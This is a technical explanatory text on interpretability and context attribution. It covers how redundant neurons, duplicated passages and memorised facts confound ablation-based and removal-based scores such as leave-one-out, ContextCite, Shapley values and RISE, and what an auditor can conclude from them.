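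In three of the four models, the core consisted of two neurons. Changing both moved the later directions more than changing either one alone, and at low doses the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. When only one was changed, the intact neuron carried part of the signal for the other. This is a reason to ablate likely partners together, even when each has a measurable effect alone.

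### Single units and shared directions

The result of an ablation also depends on what the investigator treats as one component. Suppose a network stores "this word is a name" as a direction spread evenly over 50 neurons. Removing one neuron weakens the signal by 2%, while removing the whole direction eliminates it. Each neuron looks unimportant on its own, even though no neuron is a copy or backup of another.

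In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) replaced part of the MLP layers in a 125-million-parameter language model with units that compute explicit logical combinations, such as "A and not B". Some units responded to recognisable properties of the text. The individual units were redundant, but the model used the properties they tracked. A negligible effect from removing one such unit is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores the property it tracks.

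Learned directions can also seem more important than they are. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal values into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Some directions responded strongly to particular names. Ablating one lowered the score of the preferred name by about 0.7, while the right name led the wrong one by 3.73 on average. But when Munigety ablated fifteen of these directions together, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts.

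The fifteen directions may still matter despite this result. Accuracy changes only when the lead falls below zero, so the model can lose much of its lead and still be right. Each direction responds mainly to particular names, so ablating all fifteen may remove only one or two useful signals from any given prompt. The fifteen directions also accounted for only 31% of the variation in the model's internal values at that point, compared with 99.7% for the full list, so other directions could also carry information about the names.

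Selecting directions by how distinctively they respond is also unreliable. Among these directions, the more selective ones tended to have less effect on the output (correlation −0.56). By contrast, restoring a single attention head in a corrupted run recovered the whole lead. These results come from one researcher's preprint on a small model, but they show that different choices of component can lead to opposite conclusions about the same prediction.

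### Checks on networks with built-in redundancy

Experiments on ordinary language models cannot show how many redundant parts a method has missed, because nobody has a complete list of those parts. Researchers solved this problem for attribution scores with hand-built image networks, and similar networks can be used to test methods for finding internal mechanisms.

Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The program specifies which components should matter and how they combine, so an investigator can check a proposed mechanism against it. One could compile both programs for model D, the one that adds the features and the one that checks the mark first, and test whether a method can tell them apart.

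An ordinary transformer, however, runs every layer on every input, so the compiled version of "check the mark first" cannot stop early. It has to read the lung signs and then suppress them, as A2 does in the preemption network. Tracr also keeps a program's variables in separate dimensions, while trained networks often mix them, so a method that works on a compiled network may not work on a trained one.

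Training can also force a network to learn the same thing twice. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, did this with a small transformer with two attention layers that copies a number from one position to another. During training, they switched off each layer at random 40% of the time but never both at once. Each layer therefore had to learn to copy without the other, and in the finished network either layer can do the copying alone.

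They used this network to test their own method, which splits a network's weights into simple parts and looks for a small set that reproduces the outputs on chosen inputs. Everything else goes into a leftover component. To check for copies the small set had missed, they removed each part twice, once from the full network and once from the small set alone. If removing a part barely changes the full network's output but clearly changes the small set's, the leftover component probably contains a substitute.

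The decomposition missed many of the redundant attention parts. The method penalises the number of active parts, so keeping a second copy increases the penalty without any benefit once the first reproduces the output. A minimal sufficient subset of input features leaves out copies in the same way.

Vigouroux and Sharkey ran the same check on two small language models. They found no sign of missing parts in a model that completes two common lines of Python code, but they found some evidence of missing parts in a decomposition for CSS, the web styling language. They call the test preliminary, since it works only when the substitute compensates almost completely, and it applied to only a small fraction of the parts. A missed copy would matter most to someone trying to erase a fact from a model, because deleting every part the method found could leave the fact intact in the leftover component.

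## Repeated evidence in a language model's prompt

Many systems search a collection of documents, paste the passages they find into a prompt (the text that a language model receives) and have the model answer from them. Reports repeat their main figures in summaries, tables and charts, so several passages often state the same fact. When the model answers correctly, someone may want to know which passage it used so they can check the source, credit its publisher or find out whether a planted document influenced the answer. The features here are passages rather than pixels or columns, and researchers call scoring them context attribution.

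### Scoring passages by removal

Leave-one-out scoring is occlusion applied to passages. We keep the model's original answer fixed, remove passage i, and measure how far the answer's log-probability falls:

φi = log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages except i).

With natural logarithms, a score of 2 means that removing the passage divides the answer's probability by about 7.4.

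Leave-one-out scoring takes one model run for each passage, plus one for the full prompt. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) show that far fewer runs can be enough. If the model responds smoothly when they partly suppress pieces of the prompt, the number of runs depends on the allowed error, not the prompt's length. Their method estimates the same leave-one-out scores, so the meaning of the scores doesn't change.

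ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, removes many passages at once:

1. Remove a random selection of passages, for example by keeping each one with probability ½.
2. Record the log-odds of the original answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model now gives to it.
3. Repeat, typically 64 or 128 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded values from the list of passages kept, and use its weights as scores.

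ContextCite is close to LIME applied to passages, with all samples weighted equally. It also penalises the sum of the absolute values of the fitted coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. This penalty assumes that only a few passages matter.

### Six copies of one fact

Suppose a prompt contains seven passages. Six state the same fact. Any one of them raises the answer's log-probability by 6, and the other five then add nothing. The seventh gives different evidence and adds 2. If the answer has a probability of 0.03% with no passages, it has about 12% with only the six, 0.2% with only the seventh, and 90% with all seven.

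| Method | Each copy | Seventh passage | Total for the six copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ContextCite, without the penalty | 0.19 | 2 | 1.13 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Removing the copies as a group | not scored | 2 | 6 |

Leave-one-out gives each copy a score of 0 because the other five remain when it is removed. The Shapley value averages how much a copy adds over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. A copy adds 6 if it comes before the other five and 0 otherwise. It comes before them in one sixth of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1.

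If we fit ContextCite to log-probabilities instead of log-odds, to keep the same scale as the other methods, its result is close to that of leave-one-out. A copy changes the output only when the other five are missing, which happens in 1 of 32 random prompts, so with many random prompts its weight approaches 6/32, or 0.19. The penalty would shrink that weight further. With only two copies, each would get a weight of 3, for the full total of 6. The total shrinks with more copies because a random prompt is less likely to be missing all of them.

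*Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that leave-one-out gives duplicated sentences scores near zero and that Shapley values avoid this. That is true of the copies' combined score, but the seventh passage still ranks first by Shapley value, although removing all six copies does far more damage than removing the seventh. The paper's Shapley values also come from a small separate network trained to rank sentences that people marked as supporting evidence, not from the language model that writes the answer. They can therefore help to shorten a prompt but aren't evidence of what the language model used.

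Scoring the copies as a group avoids the dilution, but none of the four methods can identify which copy the model read. As with the two programs for model D, a model that reads the first copy, and reads another only if the first is missing, would produce the same log-probabilities as a model that combines all six.

### Repeated facts in real documents

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common such copies are in long documents with charts and tables. They started with questions for which an existing benchmark marks the page containing the evidence. An AI model, Claude, followed a written protocol to list each fact that the answer needs, check the marked page, and then search the whole document for other places that establish the same fact. A strict copy had to give the same value for the same thing, so "about a third" was not a strict copy of "33%".

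Of the 154 questions in the main sample, 19.5% had a strict copy outside the marked evidence. In a larger pooled sample, the share was 54% for financial reports, which give the same figure in several statements. Two people checked 30 of the questions without seeing Claude's labels. They confirmed all 15 that Claude had labeled as having a copy, but both also found copies in 2 of the 15 it had labeled as having none. The true rate is therefore probably higher than 19.5%, perhaps 30% to 33%, though this estimate is based on very few questions.

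For the removal experiment, Yuan and colleagues gave four models six pages at a time and covered lines of text with grey boxes. For the one model that read only text, they replaced the lines with a marker. They compared facts that had copies on the six pages with controls, whose wording appeared only in the marked region. The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that stayed correct.

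| Model | Fact with copies, marked region masked | Fact with copies, every known instance masked | Control, marked region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86 | 31 | 16 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 53 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 76 | 20 | 11 |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the marked region was masked but became wrong when every known instance of the fact was masked. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so the errors came mostly from losing the fact. The redundancy is especially clear in the text-only model, where either source is enough, as in model D. Masking either the marked region or the copies alone left 76% of its answers correct, while masking both left 20%.

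The evidence is limited because each model contributed only 25 to 32 correct answers about facts with copies, and Yuan and colleagues selected the cases instead of sampling them at random. They had decided in advance that the masking would count as valid only if at most 20% of the controls survived it, not counting questions that a model could answer without the document. InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol exceeded this limit, at 20.4% and 28.4%. The researchers read the surviving cases and found that in most of them the fact was still on the pages, for instance in a picture. Such cases survive both kinds of masking, so they reduce the measured effect.

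These results matter for systems that use masking as a safeguard, such as EVICT, which hides the region a model cites and withholds the answer if hiding it changes nothing. If Qwen2.5-VL had cited the marked region every time, such a test would have withheld 86% of its correct answers about facts with copies, compared with 16% for the controls.

Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the text-only model, with 128 random removals per question. When a fact had copies, the marked block got about a third of its score in the controls, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the instances together scored about as much as a single block in the controls. This fits the calculation above for a small number of copies, but with six the total would be lower. Scores from 64 and 128 removals had a rank correlation of only 0.46, so the averages are more reliable than the ranking for any one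 question.

### When the model already knows the answer

A model may have learned the fact during training, which makes its memory another redundant source. Suppose the model in the six-copies example already gives the answer a probability of 90% with an empty prompt. Removing all six copies together then changes nothing, so the group's score is 0 instead of 6. Joint removal no longer detects the redundancy because editing the prompt can't remove the model's memory of the fact.

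Asking the question without any documents tests whether a model can answer from memory. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the three smaller models answered at most 0.6% of the questions this way and GPT-6.1 Sol answered 8.9%, so memory cannot explain most of the surviving answers. But the test can miss answers that a model recalls only when given a cue. The researchers attributed five of GPT-6.1 Sol's surviving controls to recall of the public source, although the model had failed those questions with no document. The remaining pages may have helped it recognise the document.

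Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tried to establish whether an answer came from the passages or from memory by making the two disagree:

1. Find a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
2. Replace it everywhere in the passages, including their titles, with a false value.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the model gives the false value, label the original answer as coming from the passages. If it repeats the true value, label it as coming from memory.

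The test excluded cases where the answer contained neither value or the question itself contained the value. An answer that gave both values counted as coming from the passages if it reported the false value with an objection that the source looked wrong. An earlier version of the test left the titles unchanged, so a model could take the true date from a heading and its answer would appear to come from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates of memory use.

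Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers came from memory by this definition. Abbas and colleagues then tested whether attribution scores could identify these answers. They measured success by AUROC, which is the same as the AUC used for the X-ray networks. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, largest effect of any passage | 0.541 to 0.667 |
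| Removing all the passages | 0.619 to 0.751 |
| Change in the model's uncertainty at the disputed value when the passages are removed | 0.697 to 0.877 |
| ContextCite, tested on one model | 0.507 |

ContextCite's result on Qwen2.5-7B was indistinguishable from guessing, and leave-one-out reached only 0.541 on the same answers. Abbas and colleagues explain that removing a passage takes away support for an answer but doesn't create a conflict between sources, as replacing the value does. If another passage or the model's memory supplies the same value, removal barely changes the answer, whichever source the model had been using. They acknowledge that none of these scores was designed to separate memory from passages, so the low figures limit what the scores can be used for but don't show that they fail at their original task.

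Even the best score mainly detects whether the model can produce the value without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could do this for 220 of the answers, but for 191 of those it switched to the false value when the passages contained it. Being able to produce a value without the passages is therefore poor evidence that the model answered from memory when it had them. Among those 220 answers, the best score's AUROC fell to 0.651.

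The substitution test is better evidence than deletion, but its labels describe what happens when the sources conflict. In the original prompt the sources agreed, and the model may have used both. The labels also depend on which false value is substituted. With Qwen2.5-7B, moving a date by 2 to 5 years gave a memory rate of 4.6%, while moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. The original prompts and answers were the same, so the difference must come from the model's response to an implausible date. In about a quarter of the records for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the output repeated the false value, gave the true one and included an objection to the source.

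### Teaching a model the content of its passages

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) controlled memory directly by fine-tuning three language models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They compared how four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, ranked the same passages before and after fine-tuning. Agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means the same order. The scores that depend on the answer's probability also fell after fine-tuning.

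Trinh and colleagues count this as unfaithful because, in their view, a passage that supports the answer still contributes to it after the model has learned the passage's content. That is a reasonable requirement for a measure of support. But fine-tuning produces a different model, and if this model relies less on the passage, a lower leave-one-out score is correct. Similarly, a change in scores after retraining a network was not necessarily an error.

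The researchers also built prompts with three passages from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents the model had never seen, then used the attribution scores to guess which were which. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This shows that the scores don't reveal whether a passage's content is already in the model. The result is weaker evidence about whether the scores can identify the source the model used for a particular answer, because the test kept only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages. Removing a passage of either kind might therefore have had little effect.

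### Crediting only what the rest of the prompt cannot supply

A different response to repetition is to give a passage credit only for information that nothing else in the prompt contains. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score of this kind called RISE. It uses conditional mutual information, like the MCIR score from the same lead author. For a passage Ci and the model's output T, they compute

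Δi = I(Ci; T | all the other passages)

and divide it by the sum of these values over all passages, so that the scores add up to 1.

In the six-copies example, each copy gets 0 because the other five determine its content. The seventh passage gets 1, all of the credit, although the copies contribute three times as much to the answer's log-probability.

Sengupta and colleagues illustrate their aim with directions to a café. Person A says to turn left, B repeats it and C says to turn right. They want A to get most of the credit and B almost none. Their formula cannot do this if B's advice is an exact copy, since A then adds nothing to B either. They prove that exact duplicates both score zero, but also claim that adding a redundant passage leaves every existing score unchanged. These statements conflict, because duplicating a fact that has a positive score reduces that score to zero. As with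 MCIR, crediting only A would require an extra rule about which copy is the original.

RISE can also differ from leave-one-out by missing a copy that the model uses. Suppose a model uses only the first copy and would not use the other five even if the first were missing. Leave-one-out correctly gives the first copy a score of 6. RISE gives it 0 because an exact copy elsewhere in the prompt determines its content, regardless of how the model uses it.

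The experiments give little reason to prefer RISE for finding which passage the model used. On 30 prompts with overlapping passages, RISE and leave-one-out had the same reported averages for GPT-2 on both measures. In another test, which measured how much each method divided credit among duplicates (lower is better), RISE scored 0.50, better than a removal method (0.73) but worse than attention weights (0.29).

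RISE measures how much information a prompt would lose if we dropped one passage and kept the rest. This is useful for shortening prompts, as long as we recompute the scores after each removal. Dropping every passage with a score of zero at once would delete all six copies and lose the fact.

### What an auditor could claim

An auditor first needs a list of the copies. Searching for the key words or numbers finds most of them but also many false matches, since a figure such as 41% can refer to different things. Yuan and colleagues had a model write out the fact, search for candidate passages and check each one. After a person reviewed the results, the researchers estimated that this method found 55% of the pages with copies and that 68% of the pages it selected did contain a copy. A model can help with the search, but an auditor who relies on it alone may leave a copy in the prompt and wrongly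 conclude that the answer did not depend on the fact.

With the list in hand, the auditor can test several claims about, say, passage 3 in the six-copies example.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Passage 3 supports the answer | It states the fact | True of all six copies |
| The answer did not need passage 3 | Removing it alone changes nothing | True of each copy |
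| The answer depended on the fact being in the prompt | Removing all six copies lowers the answer's probability; removing as much unrelated text does not | True, with a fall of 6 in log-probability |
| Passage 3 could replace the other copies | Keeping it and removing the other five changes nothing | True of each copy |
| The model follows passage 3 when the copies disagree | Give each copy a different value and see which one the model repeats | Unknown without a further test |
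| The model read passage 3 and not the other copies | Measurements inside the model | Unknown |

The auditor needs to run the test with different values several times, swapping the values between passages, because the model may assign one date a higher probability regardless of which passage contains it. Even a consistent result would apply to a prompt whose passages conflict, whereas those in the original prompt agreed. Measurements inside the model could provide evidence about the original prompt, but ablating a component can activate backup components that compensate for its loss.

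The model's own citation is weak evidence for the last claim. In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89% to 100% of the answers that kept the true value still cited a passage, although that value no longer appeared in any passage.

If removing all the copies leaves the answer unchanged, the auditor cannot conclude that the model ignored them. The model may have read them but already known the fact, or the auditor may have missed a copy. If removing them changes the answer, as in the example, the auditor can report that the answer depended on the fact stated in these six passages, that any one of them would have been enough, and that the tests do not show which one the model used.
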